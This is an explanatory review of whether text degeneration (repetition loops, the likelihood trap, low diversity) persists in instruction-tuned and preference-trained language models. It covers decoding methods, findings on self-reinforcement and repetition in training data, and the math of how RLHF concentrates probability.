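# Does text degeneration persist in large instruction-tuned and preference-trained language models?

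## Repetition and the gap between likelihood and quality before chat models

Text degeneration is the repetitive, dull or empty output that a language model produces when its decoding method, the procedure for choosing words, aims for high probability. Researchers described it around 2019 in models such as OpenAI's GPT-2, which would start a sensible paragraph and then repeat one sentence over and over. Chat models are built from the same kind of model but seem largely free of the problem, even with a decoding method that used to cause it reliably. Whether the problem is gone or only harder to see depends on how we define it.

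### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Most of what follows uses a toy model with invented numbers. After "The weather today is", it gives "very" a probability of 0.6 and "fine" 0.4. After "very", it gives "cold" 0.4, "hot" 0.35 and "wet" 0.25. After "fine", it gives a full stop 0.9 and "and" 0.1.

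The probability of a longer text follows from the chain rule: multiply the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it.

$$P(x_1 \dots x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1 \dots x_{i-1})$$

So "very cold" has probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and "fine" followed by a full stop has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Multiplying hundreds of such probabilities gives a tiny number, so researchers usually add their logarithms instead. The natural logarithm of 0.24 is −1.43 nats, and that of 0.36 is −1.02 nats.

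The probabilities come from maximum likelihood training. The developer runs human text through the model and adjusts its parameters to raise the log-probability of each token that comes next in the text. If 60 of 100 occurrences of the phrase in the corpus continue with "very" and 40 with "fine", the training loss is lowest when the model assigns them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A model trained only this way is called a base model. It is usually scored by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A model that gave every token in the text a probability of one in twelve would have a perplexity of 12.

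A decoding method turns the probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the toy model writes "very cold". The single most probable complete output, called the mode, is "fine" with a full stop. Greedy decoding misses it because "fine" is less probable than "very" as the first word. Beam search extends several partial texts by every token in the vocabulary at each step and keeps the few most probable results. With a width of two, it keeps both "very" and "fine" and finds the mode. With a real vocabulary, all but very short texts have too many possible continuations to search them all, so beam search is also an approximation.

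The alternative is to draw the next token at random. A temperature $t$ changes the distribution before the draw by raising each probability to the power $1/t$ and rescaling the results to sum to one. At $t = 0.5$, the toy model's 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31. As $t$ approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding. Top-k sampling restricts the draw to the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, restricts it to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. After "very", with $p = 0.7$, that set is "cold" and "hot", so "wet" is excluded and the other two probabilities are rescaled to 0.53 and 0.47.

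Entropy, $H = -\sum p \ln p$, measures how uncertain the draw is. The choice between "very" and "fine" has an entropy of 0.67 nats, and the exponential of that, 1.96, is the effective number of options. After "fine", where one token has almost all the probability, the entropy is 0.33 nats and the effective number is 1.38. A model's output entropy is the average entropy over the tokens of its own outputs, and its branching factor is the exponential of that average.

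A base model continues text, so given "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with another quiz question. Instruction tuning trains the model further on instructions paired with good responses, which might raise the probability of "Paris" as the next word from, say, 0.3 to 0.95. Preference training uses judgments of which response is better. If raters pick response A over response B in 80 of 100 comparisons, the training raises the probability of A relative to B. Developers do this either with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a second model to predict the judgments and uses its scores as the reward, or with methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which train on the comparisons directly. Post-training includes instruction tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The early work on degeneration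 used models without any instruction tuning or preference training.

### Loops in GPT-2

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known demonstration. The researchers gave GPT-2 Large (roughly 770 million parameters) the openings of 5,000 web documents from outside its training data and had it continue each one for up to 200 tokens, using various decoding methods. In one example, beam search continued a news item about unicorns in the Andes and soon began repeating the name of a Mexican university over and over. They counted a text as stuck when it ended with a phrase of at least two tokens repeated at least three times.

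| Source of the text | Perplexity under GPT-2 Large | Texts stuck in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Top-k (k = 40) with temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Sampling from the full distribution | 22.73 | 0.22% |

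Beam search looks better than greedy decoding here, but Holtzman and colleagues attribute much of the improvement from wider beams to shorter texts. At beam widths of 64 or more, GPT-2 tended to end the text right after the prompt.

The perplexity column shows that GPT-2 gave the loops a far higher probability than human writing, which suggests that they did not arise because beam search missed better and more probable text. The human text has a perplexity of 12.38, or about 2.5 nats per token, and the greedy text has a perplexity of 1.50, or about 0.4 nats per token. Over 200 tokens, the negative log-probability is therefore roughly 500 nats for the human text and 80 for the greedy text. Sampling from the full distribution has the opposite problem of producing text that is too improbable. The vocabulary holds tens of thousands of improbable tokens, which together carry enough probability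 that sampling repeatedly selects one, and the text drifts into nonsense.

Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that the problem stems from a property of human language. People avoid stating the obvious, so natural text seldom stays predictable for long, and a method that makes every word as predictable as possible will produce text unlike it. They therefore predicted that larger models trained on the same per-word objective were unlikely to solve the problem.

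### Counting repeated phrases

The share of texts that end in a loop gives no idea of how much repetition there is within a text. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, measured that with what is here called rep-n, based on n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive tokens:

$$\text{rep-}n = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{number of all } n\text{-grams}}$$

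If each word counts as a token, "the cat saw the cat saw the dog" has seven 2-grams, of which four are distinct ("the cat", "cat saw", "saw the", "the dog"), so its rep-2 is 1 − 4/7, or 0.43. It has five 4-grams, of which four are distinct, so its rep-4 is 0.2. A true loop scores much higher. Ten copies of a ten-word sentence with no repeated words contain 97 4-grams, only ten of them distinct, which gives a rep-4 of 0.90.

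Welleck and colleagues trained a Transformer (the architecture GPT-2 also uses) on Wikipedia articles and had it greedily continue 50-token openings for 100 tokens each. On average, 43% of the n-grams in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. On their test set, rep-4 was 0.442 for greedy decoding, 0.523 for beam search and 0.006 for human text. These percentages can't be compared directly with the GPT-2 percentages above, which are shares of texts rather than of phrases within texts.

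The bias is present before any loop has formed. With human-written text as the context, the model's most probable next token had already occurred in the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the true next token. The model's top choices were also less varied, covering about 11,600 different tokens over a held-out set, compared with 18,900 in the real text.

Welleck and colleagues disagreed with the conjecture about human language and attributed the repetition to the training objective. Maximum likelihood training fits the whole distribution over next tokens and puts no special weight on getting the top token right, although greedy decoding uses only that token. It also trains the model to predict one token at a time, always after human text and never after the model's own output. Their main evidence is that a short period of further training that penalised repeats, which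 they called unlikelihood training, cut repetition sharply while hardly changing perplexity. This shows that two models can predict text equally well but loop to very different degrees. It is weaker evidence about whether the most predictable text can ever be good, which was the other half of the conjecture.

### Why a loop keeps going

A model might repeat a sentence once by accident, but it is harder to explain why it then never stops. Holtzman and colleagues had noticed that the probability of a phrase rises with every repetition, and *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) measured this systematically. For the sentence "I love oranges," for example, the paper compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love", and so on with more copies in front.

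For the full experiment they used a model of 750 million parameters trained on Wikipedia text. They took 1,000 sentences each from books and from Wikipedia, and made another 1,000 by stringing random tokens together. They repeated each sentence 100 times, ran the whole through the model, and read off at every copy

- the average probability of the sentence's tokens,
- the share of tokens that had become more probable than they were in the first copy, and
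- the share that had become more probable and were also the model's top choice, which are the tokens greedy decoding would reproduce.

All of these rose almost steadily with the number of copies and then levelled off. One earlier occurrence made more than 90% of the tokens more probable, even in the strings of random tokens. Xu and colleagues call this the self-reinforcement effect.

Self-reinforcement is stronger for sentences that are more probable to begin with. When repeated, sentences from books and Wikipedia rose in probability faster than random strings. Xu and colleagues also split the Wikipedia sentences into five equal groups by initial probability, and the groups that started higher ended higher. Greedy decoding is therefore especially prone to repetition, because it writes the high-probability sentences that reinforcement lifts most. Each time such a sentence recurs, another recurrence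 becomes more likely, and once its tokens are near maximum probability, greedy decoding cannot choose any others. Sampling helps because its sentences start out less probable and because an unlikely token can break the match with the earlier copy.

Feeding a model a hundred copies by hand may be an artificial test, but Xu and colleagues chose it because real outputs do not always loop, and real loops often contain small changes that make the token-by-token comparison impossible. *Penalty Decoding* (2023), which studies how to reduce the effect, measured it during ordinary generation and found the same ordering, with strong self-reinforcement under greedy decoding and much less under sampling.

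Xu and colleagues left the deeper cause open, but Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) offer a plausible one in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*. They counted words in 5.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and found that the more often a word had already occurred in a window of 1,024 tokens, the more likely it was to occur again. An article about whales, for example, keeps mentioning whales. A model trained to predict such text will learn this pattern, and it seems to extend it to whole sentences, which human writers rarely repeat. Some of the training text may also contain repeated sentences, since *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) notes that training corpora often include large amounts of repetitive material. Yan and colleagues also found that copying helps a model keep to the format of the worked examples in its prompt.

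They also found the effect in much larger base models, the OPT family up to 30 billion parameters and LLaMA up to 65 billion. In the smallest LLaMA, repeating "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" from 0.03 to almost 1. Repeating strings of random tokens also raised their probability to near 1, whereas the smaller model of Xu and colleagues had shown only a weaker effect for such strings. So the underlying tendency did not fade in these larger models, whatever has happened to visible loops since GPT-2.

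This reinforcement has a limit, though. In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) repeated single nouns up to 30 times and measured their probability in two places. Directly after the repeats, it rose and then levelled off in all three models tested. Inside a new sentence that followed the repeats, it rose at first and then fell in nearly all of 13 openly available models. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, the average probability in the new sentence peaked at 0.22 after three copies and fell to 0.065 after thirty. Wang tested prompts, not generated text, so this is indirect evidence about loops. Still, it suggests that reinforcement favours continuing a pattern already under way, and that a model that has started a different sentence may be less likely to return to the loop.

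### The likelihood trap

Repetition loops are a conspicuous example of a more general mismatch between likelihood and quality. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) examined how the average quality of text varies with its likelihood. They had GPT-2 continue short openings and selected 100 continuations from across the whole range of likelihoods. Then 146 crowdworkers (136 according to the paper's appendix) rated them on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality".

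Zhang and colleagues found that quality ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58 and then fell, a decline they named the likelihood trap. The continuations in their main study were 30 tokens long, so the turning point lies near −1.9 per token, or a typical token probability of about 0.14. For an opening about a telephone menu, a continuation at −229 was gibberish, one at −86 was sensible, and one at −23 was a few words followed by a copy of the opening.

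Ordinary random sampling rarely lands in the trap, since fewer than 0.5% of GPT-2's samples lay above the turning point. Getting there requires deliberately searching for high-probability text. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness of raw model probabilities to the training objective, which ensures that good text gets a high probability but does not prevent bad text from getting one too.

But likelihood alone does not determine quality. Raters compared pairs of texts with the same total log-probability, one drawn at temperature 0.7 and the other from the unaltered distribution, and clearly preferred the former. A decoding method built to aim for high total likelihood while discarding any text whose likelihood was past the turning point did worse than every established method it was compared with. The turning point is an average over prompts with quite different ranges of likelihood,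 so a single cutoff fits many of them badly.

Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, offer an explanation for the turning point from information theory. It starts from a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips, the mode, is all heads, but nobody expects to see it. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is about eleven million times less probable, but there are more than $10^{28}$ such sequences, so a typical outcome resembles one of them. Measured as information, $-\ln P$, all heads comes to 51 nats, while a sequence with 60 heads comes to 67, which is exactly the entropy of 100 flips. The mode therefore carries less information than the process normally produces.

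Their expected information hypothesis is that text seems human-like when its information content is close to the entropy of natural language, and unnatural when it is much higher or lower. If the model $q$ approximates human language well, good text $y$ should have $-\log q(y)$ near the entropy $H(q)$, and there is no reason to expect it to be the most probable text.

To test this, they used GPT-2 adapted to write stories and BART adapted to summarise news. They estimated the entropy for each prompt from 100 random samples, and had five annotators rate each of 200 texts per task and decoding method. The information content of the human-written texts and the top-rated model texts clustered around the estimated entropy, while that of the badly rated texts was well below it. The best texts fell within one standard deviation of the entropy more often than random samples did, and texts within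 that range had higher average ratings than those outside it.

This is good evidence that overly predictable text is bad, but it barely tests the other half of the hypothesis, that overly surprising text is bad. Nearly all decoding methods push towards high probability, so fewer than 5% of the rated texts were *less* probable than the band. Few would doubt that extremely surprising text is bad, however. Some of the low ratings may also be a response to repetition and not to predictability as such, because once a loop is running, each further copy adds almost no information, so looping text will always lie far below the entropy.

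### What would count as persistence

These early models often had both repetition and a bad mode, meaning that their most probable output was poor, but the two faults are different. Meister and colleagues point to machine translation, where a model's most probable output is often the empty string, which is useless but contains no repetition. Conversely, a decoding method such as top-p sampling can avoid loops by staying away from the mode, without improving the mode itself.

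A model can write texts that are each fluent and free of repetition but still much like one another. Holtzman and colleagues measured this similarity with Self-BLEU, which scores how much of its wording each text shares with all the others. Human texts scored 0.31, and texts from greedy decoding scored 0.50. Rep-n would not measure this similarity, and a reader who sees a single answer would not notice it.

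Asking whether degeneration persists in chat models therefore means asking whether they still repeat themselves within a text, whether their most probable output is still poor, and whether their answers have become too similar to each other. A model could do well on any one of these and badly on another.

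## How model size and instruction tuning change repetition

Chat models differ from GPT-2 in at least two ways that could explain why they repeat themselves less. They are much larger, and their developers trained them further on instructions and human preferences. Most chat models have both differences, so the useful evidence comes from comparisons that vary only one.

### Larger base models

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of model size in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, using OPT, a family of base models from Meta. Under greedy decoding, rep-2 fell sharply as the models grew to 6.7 billion parameters. Beyond that size the gains shrank, and OPT-66B, with about ten times as many parameters, still produced heavily repetitive text. They concluded that increasing model size is an inefficient way to reduce repetition.

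A better base model also reduces repetition more on some tasks than on others. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Open-Ended Text Generation via Adaptive Decoding*, had GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama-2-7B (7 billion) continue 1,000 Wikipedia passages and 1,000 story prompts for up to 256 tokens. With greedy decoding, rep-2 on Wikipedia was 71.86% for GPT2-XL and 43.71% for Llama-2-7B. The gap was much smaller on stories, where GPT2-XL scored 82.00% and Llama-2-7B 77.32%. Human text scored about 4% to 7% on both tasks. One possible reason for the difference between tasks is that the start of an encyclopedia article supplies names and dates to build on, while a story prompt leaves almost everything open. Llama-2-7B was also trained on far more text than GPT2-XL, so its lead may not come from size alone.

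Zhu and colleagues also report repetition in a far larger base model, OpenAI's davinci-002, which they describe as the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 base model. They prompted it with a sentence about Barack Obama's birth in Honolulu, followed by the unfinished "He was born in". Under greedy decoding, the model filled in the year, gave the full date, and then repeated that Obama was born in Honolulu. From this, they infer that repetition appears to be independent of model size. One prompt can't support that conclusion, particularly one that already contains "was born in" twice, and the conclusion conflicts with the steep fall in repetition among the smaller OPT models. The example does show that a model with 175 billion parameters can still repeat itself.

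In the Pythia base models, larger size and longer training each reduced repetition, but neither eliminated it. Larger models usually also train on more text, but *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) could separate the two effects because Pythia's eight model sizes were trained on the same data in the same way, with copies saved at many points in training. With greedy decoding, larger models repeated items less often when asked for lists of facts. The 6.9-billion-parameter model mainly repeated itself when it had trained on only 2 to 4 billion tokens, and did so less as training continued.

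### Instruction tuning on different data

Li and colleagues suspected that repetition in the output comes from repetition in the training text. They sorted the texts in each of five datasets by rep-2, split each dataset into six parts with equal numbers of words, and trained a small GPT-2 from scratch on each part. Models trained on more repetitive parts produced more repetitive greedy output, and the output was more than ten times as repetitive as the training text. However, sorting by repetition probably also sorts by subject and style, since some kinds of article reuse their terms more than others. The same amount of repetition in training could also lead to different amounts in the output, depending on the dataset.

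If this is right, instruction tuning might help simply because instruction data contains little repetition. Li and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with two sets of instruction data and a mixture of them. One was Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with answers. They made the other by putting 50,000 sentences from Wikitext-103, a corpus of Wikipedia articles, into the same instruction format. They fine-tuned the model with QLoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters, and then used greedy decoding to generate responses to Wikitext-103 test passages in that format.

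| Fine-tuning data | Rep-2 of the data | Rep-2 of the output | Rep-4 of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.79% | 38.52% |
| Alpaca | 5.54% | 15.08% | 8.93% |
| Alpaca and Wikipedia | 9.67% | 41.63% | 32.29% |
| Wikipedia | 10.31% | 54.10% | 36.80% |

Training on Alpaca cut rep-2 by more than two thirds, while training on the Wikipedia set raised it, although both sets used the same instruction format. So training on the format does not by itself stop repetition, and the content of the answers matters a great deal. The Wikipedia set may not have made repetition worse overall, because the model trained on it scored slightly lower on rep-4 than the untuned model, but it did not reduce repetition nearly as much as Alpaca did.

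It is less clear that the amount of repetition in Alpaca's answers made the difference, because they also cover different topics from Wikipedia and are mostly short and complete. A model trained on them also learns when to stop, which lowers rep-2 even if the model is as prone to repeat itself as before. For example, if a model keeps repeating a ten-word sentence that contains no repeated words, rep-2 is 0.90 after ten copies, 0.47 after two, and 0 after one. Some of Alpaca's benefit could therefore come from ending the answer before a loop forms.

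The mixture model's 41.63% is also weak evidence about how it would handle an ordinary request, because the test prompts had the same form as the Wikipedia half of its training data. The model could have learned to continue those prompts like a Wikipedia article and to answer everything else like Alpaca. Training models on two instruction sets with matching topics and answer lengths but different amounts of repetition would separate these explanations.

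### Hiding repetition during training

Li and colleagues ran a better controlled test on GPT-2, using a method they call repetition dropout. It works on attention, the part of a Transformer that lets the model use earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. During training, the method finds each two-token phrase that occurs more than once in a text and, with probability 0.6, hides all its occurrences from attention. In an article about lobsters, the model will then often have to predict the fifth "the lobster" without access to the first four. The method chooses which phrases to hide separately for each layer of the model. During generation, attention works normally.

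Unlike the sorted datasets, this method keeps the whole training text and changes only how much the model can rely on repetitions in it. As a control, Li and colleagues trained another model with the same number of tokens hidden at random. They also tested the earlier remedies of unlikelihood training, from Welleck and colleagues, and ScaleGrad, which adjusts the training signal to favour words that are new to the text. They trained all the models on Wikitext-103 and had them continue 32-token openings for 128 tokens using greedy decoding.

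| Training method | Rep-2 | Perplexity on real text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maximum likelihood | 47.05% | 21.98 |
| Random tokens hidden | 38.33% | 23.50 |
| Repeated phrases hidden | 9.78% | 28.26 |
| Unlikelihood, applied per token | 36.77% | 21.93 |
| ScaleGrad | 12.49% | 24.72 |
| Human text | 3.56% | – |

Hiding repeated phrases worked far better than hiding random tokens, so the benefit does not come from dropout in general. Rep-2 also fell from 51.74% to 10.15% for a model trained on legal documents and from 73.96% to 25.24% for one trained on web pages. Li and colleagues found a similar drop, from 54.26% to 11.36%, when they fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on Wikitext-103.

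Hiding repetition made the model worse at predicting human text. Perplexity rose from 21.98 to 28.26, and it rose further as the researchers hid more of the repetition. ScaleGrad achieved most of the same reduction in repetition with less than half the increase in perplexity.

Li and colleagues examined 300 repeated two-word phrases in Wikitext-103. Almost half were grammatical, such as those with articles and conjunctions, about a quarter belonged to the topic of the text, and another quarter were stock phrases such as "pair of". They then hid the earlier occurrences from an ordinary GPT-2 and measured how well it predicted the later ones. The probability of the later occurrences dropped noticeably only for words that belonged to the topic. Copying from the context therefore seems to help predict what an article will mention again, so maximum likelihood training rewards it, and greedy decoding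 overuses it.

### Is repetition in the data the common cause?

Li and colleagues argue that their finding unifies earlier explanations of degeneration, which blamed the likelihood objective, self-reinforcement, and high-inflow words (words that many other words tend to lead to). Each explanation came with a remedy that worked to some extent. According to Li and colleagues, these remedies all penalise repetition in the training data.

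They tested this by applying an earlier remedy only to repeated words to see whether it still worked. The original remedy for high-inflow words joins common pairs of them into single tokens. Joining every such pair reduced rep-2 from 47.05% to 41.91%. Joining only the pairs that were repeated reduced it to 43.62%, while joining the same number of random pairs raised it to 52.41%. These results support the claim quite well, although the remedy's total effect is small.

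The ScaleGrad result is less favourable. ScaleGrad normally treats every earlier word in the text as a candidate for the penalty, which brings rep-2 down to 12.49%. When Li and colleagues limited it to repeated words, which make up 19% of the training words, rep-2 was 17.53%, compared with 22.97% for a random selection of the same size. Repeated words were the better target, but the random selection achieved about four fifths of the reduction that they did. Roughly one in five of the random words would have been repeated ones by chance, which seems too few to account for the result. Penalising repetition is probably an important part of why ScaleGrad works, but this experiment does not show that it is the whole reason.

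The argument against the likelihood objective also has a problem, because repetition dropout changes what the model learns to predict. Li and colleagues argue that the objective can't be the most important factor, since the model with repetition dropout also trains on likelihood and repeats little. But ordinary training fits the next token given all the text so far, while repetition dropout fits it given text with parts missing. Welleck and colleagues could reply that the ordinary objective does lead to repetition when the data contains some, and that both conditions are necessary, which would make the two explanations compatible.

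The evidence on self-reinforcement is thinner. Li and colleagues show that topic words are generally more probable at their second appearance in real text than at their first. They also give examples in which a model trained with repetition dropout escapes the loops that ordinary GPT-2 falls into. These results and the word counts of Yan and colleagues fit Li and colleagues' view that self-reinforcement is a by-product of learning from repetitive text. *Repetitions are not all alike* compares repetition that arises during ordinary generation with repetition induced by a prompt full of copies. Greedy decoding can produce the same loop in both cases. But the two kinds of repetition clearly differed under top-p sampling, where the loop from the repetitive prompt stayed close to its greedy version even at high values of $p$. Several mechanisms may therefore sustain repetition, even if a model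 learns all of them from repetitive text.

### From repetition to invented facts

A model can repeat itself less without writing better text. Ivgi and colleagues propose that repetition is one of several fallback behaviours that a model shows when it lacks the knowledge to continue. Another is hallucination, where the model invents something plausible but false. They also describe an intermediate behaviour, where the model repeats a pattern with small changes, such as the same statement with a different name.

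The researchers wrote 95 questions that each had at most 15 well-known answers and prompted models to list 25, so that the models would run out of answers they knew. When asked for 25 planets in the solar system, one model listed the eight planets and Pluto, then Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno, and then cycled through those last four names until it reached 25. The researchers counted the first appearance of each answer as correct or invented and every later appearance as a repetition.

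Larger Pythia models gave more correct answers and fewer repetitions, but also more invented answers. The researchers then asked about people and things that do not exist, so no answer could be correct. Invented answers rose from about 15% of the total in models with fewer than a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones, while the share of repetitions fell. None of the models abstained, which would have been the right response.

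Instruction tuning had a similar effect. Ivgi and colleagues compared base models from the Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families with their tuned versions, and on average the tuned versions repeated less and invented more. In the OLMo and Llama families, the share of invented answers almost doubled in some comparisons. Llama 3 70B was an exception, because its tuned version gave fewer answers of every kind and more often stopped early or changed the subject. Among the answers it gave, the share of invented ones stayed about the same. When told to list only facts they were sure of and then stop, nearly all the tuned models invented even more.

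These comparisons do not show how much preference training contributes, because the Llama 2 chat models had both instruction tuning and preference training. Dolly, an instruction-tuned version of Pythia, changed in the same direction but by less. That could mean preference training adds to the effect, but Dolly also had less fine-tuning overall.

Within a single output, models usually followed the same order, giving correct answers first, then invented ones, then repetitions. This happened far more often than chance would predict. Even fairly strong models may therefore start repeating if an answer goes on long enough. Raising the sampling temperature of Pythia-12B replaced repetitions with invented answers and reduced the number of correct ones.

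Asking for 25 answers when only eight exist is unusual and pushes a model towards repeating or inventing answers. When the researchers left the number out of the prompt, larger Pythia models still repeated less than smaller ones (9.7 against 16.4) and invented more (6.2 against 2.9), so the shift does not depend on requesting a set number of answers. A lower repetition score can mean that a model knows more, or only that it invents answers instead of repeating them, which is harder to notice.

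### Models from 2025 and 2026

All these comparisons use models from 2024 or earlier. A search found no such measurement for matching base and instruct versions of Qwen3, Gemma 3 or OLMo 3. Recent work on loops often tests only tuned models. For example, the main benchmark in *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) tests only instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models. Such studies can show that tuned models still repeat themselves, but not how much tuning reduced repetition.

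Instruction-tuned models still repeat themselves, at least the smaller open ones. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) gave eleven instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters inputs with sentences repeated up to 200 times, much as Xu and colleagues had done with an older base model. All eleven showed self-reinforcement. After a single copy, the typical token already had a probability above 0.9 of continuing the repetition. After 200 copies, that probability was about 0.998 in Llama-3.2-3B, the model with the weakest effect, and closer to 1 in the others. Instruction tuning has evidently not removed the tendency to continue a loop.

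Whether the models enter a loop depends strongly on what they write. Chen and Wang had them generate up to 3,000 tokens with their developers' recommended sampling settings. They counted a loop when a span of at least four tokens occurred at least five times in a row and covered at least 60 tokens in total.

| Model | Loops in prose | Loops in structured text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 21% |
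| Llama-3.1-8B | 7% | 16% |

Structured text here means tables, lists, logs, dialogue, and data formats such as JSON. In three further models, loops appeared in 1% to 34% of the structured outputs. Most loops in Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B also ran until the token limit. A test on ordinary prose, which most of the early work used, would have shown no loops in Qwen3-4B. A likely reason for the difference is that a table or data file correctly repeats the same labels in every row, so a model that copies much of the previous row may go on to copy all of it.

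Repetition can also depend on the subject. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) counted texts with repetition loops from 13 models and found loops in about 12–14% of Mistral's responses on health misinformation, in data from both 2024 and 2026. Differences between developers' models are hard to explain. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025) found noticeably more repetition in Llama-3.1 models than in OLMo-2 and Mixtral, and suggests that the sampling settings may have suited Llama poorly or that OLMo's training data may contain fewer duplicates. The second explanation would fit Li and colleagues' view that repetition comes from the training data, but the paper tested neither.

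Much larger tuned models also degenerate without the chat format. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) sampled 256,000 outputs from 16 post-trained models with 3 to 671 billion parameters, using a temperature of 1.0 and top-p of 0.9. Each prompt was only a short opening such as "Actually,", without the chat template (the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's). In 6.8% of the outputs, a phrase of at least ten characters occurred at least five times in a row and filled at least 5% of the text. The rate ranged from 1.9% for DeepSeek models to 10.3% for Qwen models, and more than 96% of the repetitive outputs continued to the 4,096-token limit.

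In the GPT-OSS and Qwen models, repetition began after more than 6,000 characters on average, so a test that stops after 200 tokens, like the one on GPT-2, would miss most of it. With the chat template, the same kind of opening often led the model to ask a short question about what the user wanted. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from the way chat models usually work, which is to answer a definite request and then stop. But Kwon and Zou do not include base models for comparison, so the rates they report may still be much lower than those of the same models before post-training. More than a quarter of the degenerate outputs from Qwen and GPT-OSS included polite phrases left over from post-training, such as "feel free to" and "let me know".

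## How post-training concentrates probability on fewer outputs

Instruction-tuned models still continue a loop once it has started, but they seem to enter loops less often than their base models. One likely reason is that post-training moves probability onto a smaller set of outputs. For preference training, this shift follows from the mathematics of the objective.

### The RLHF objective and its optimum

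RLHF starts from a reference model, usually one that has already had instruction tuning. For a given prompt, let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the probability that the reference model gives to a complete response $y$, $\pi(y)$ the probability under the model in training, and $r(y)$ the reward. RLHF looks for the $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

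The first term is the average reward of the model's own responses. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two models give identical probabilities and grows as their probabilities become more different. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains that the penalty is meant to limit over-optimisation, where the model finds responses that get a high reward without being good.

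The best possible $\pi$ has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the sum of the numerator over all responses. To see why, solve this equation for the reward, which gives $r(y) = \beta \ln(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)) + \beta \ln Z$, and put the result into the objective. The terms in $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel and leave $\beta \ln Z - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Only the divergence depends on $\pi$, and it is smallest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

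So at the optimum, each response's probability is its original probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If one response has a reward 0.5 higher than another, its probability relative to the other's grows by a factor of 1.65 at $\beta = 1$ and 148 at $\beta = 0.1$. DPO has the same optimum.

### What happens to a 60% preference

Suppose the reference model gives two answers, A and B, a probability of 0.5 each, and 60% of raters prefer A. Reward models usually follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which the share of raters who prefer A is

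$$\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}.$$

If raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, $e^{r(A) - r(B)}$ must be 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the reward gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. At the optimum, the odds of A against B are then $1.5^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, the model outputs A 60% of the time, which matches the raters. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are $1.5^{10}$, or about 57.7, and the model outputs A 57.7/58.7, or 98%, of the time.

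Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general result for two outcomes. If a share $p$ of raters prefers $y$, its probability at the optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, p^{1/\beta}$. They report that developers typically choose a $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' preferences to a power between 10 and 100. For two answers that start out equally likely, the formula gives A these shares of the outputs:

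| Raters who prefer A | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

In the 60% case, the effective number of answers (the exponential of the entropy) falls from 2 in the reference model to 1.96 at $\beta = 1$ and 1.09 at $\beta = 0.1$. Slocum and colleagues argue that the same thing happens when the choice hardly matters, such as between two synonyms, and that the model will use one of them nearly all the time. According to the table, a 51% preference has this effect at $\beta = 0.01$ but not at $\beta = 0.1$, where the less popular word would still appear 40% of the time.

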